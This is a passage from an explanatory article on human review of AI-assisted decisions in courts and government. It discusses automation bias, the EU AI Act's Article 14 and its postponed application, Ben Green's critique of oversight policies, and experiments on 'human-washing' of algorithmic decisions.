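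Judges may also review an AI's work without realising it when they read a clerk's memo. In the survey, 39.8% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but some did not know whether their staff used it at all, and about a quarter had no official policy on it. A judge who knew that AI was involved might accept the memo almost as readily, since several experiments found that people follow human and machine advice about equally, but would know what kind of error to look for.

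The recidivism experiments are a poor model for this kind of use. The closest parallel in the earlier research is the study in which physicians checked a language model's sources and often followed its wrong answers when they believed the sources supported them. None of the studies described here is a comparable experiment with judges.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Automation bias, named in Article 14, is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. According to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, the article lists five things that the person overseeing a system must be able to do, including understanding the system's capacities and limitations, staying aware of automation bias, and disregarding or overriding the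 output. The organisation that uses the system must separately give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Both dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 14, so no one has yet seen how authorities will enforce it.

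Enforcing the provision on automation bias will be difficult. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that the Act makes AI providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, and argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can put a warning in the manual but does not decide how many cases an official must finish in a day. Awareness alone may also achieve little. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed a language model's errors, and the Wisconsin warnings did not change laypeople's bail decisions. An agency could therefore fully meet the requirement without catching any more errors.

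In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. He says the policies therefore make it seem acceptable for governments to use flawed algorithms, and let agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for them. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it.

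The field evidence gives some reason to think Green's claim about human ability is too general. The Dane County judge set cash bail less often than the tool recommended, which spared people unnecessary bail. The hotline staff in Allegheny County followed wrong labels less often than correct ones. A defender of the AI Act can also reply that it does not rely on a reviewer to make a bad system acceptable, because it has separate rules on risk management and accuracy.

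This reply weakens Green's criticism more than his proposal. Reviewers did well in those two places partly because they had information that the tool lacked. An agency can't assume its own staff will have that advantage, which is a reason to demand evidence for each arrangement. The Act requires that a reviewer be able to override the system, but it sets no minimum for how many errors the reviewer must catch. But Green's standard could delay a useful system for years while researchers collect enough rare errors to test the oversight. If the existing process is worse, that delay harms people.

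### How a reviewer makes a machine seem fair

Recent experiments support Green's concern that human oversight can make flawed systems seem acceptable. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*) asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human judge, an algorithm, or a human judge who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The human's review was either thorough or brief, according to Hermstrüwer's summary of the research (2026, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*).

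Participants considered decisions by the algorithm alone less fair than those by a human judge. Adding a human reviewer, even for a minimal review, removed this difference among white and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found that people viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI about as favourably as human ones, but rated decisions by an AI alone as significantly less fair.

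Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If the public approves of a glance at the file as much as a careful review, a court under pressure to save time has little reason to require careful review. Complaints about unfairness are then also an unreliable way to detect poor oversight, because the reviewer's presence may prevent complaints without correcting errors.

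Someone might reasonably consider a decision fairer when a human is answerable for it, even if that person spent little time on it, so the participants' view was not necessarily naive. But they were evaluating a procedure in someone else's case. A defendant who later learned that the judge had missed an obvious mistake in the score might feel differently, and these experiments did not test that.
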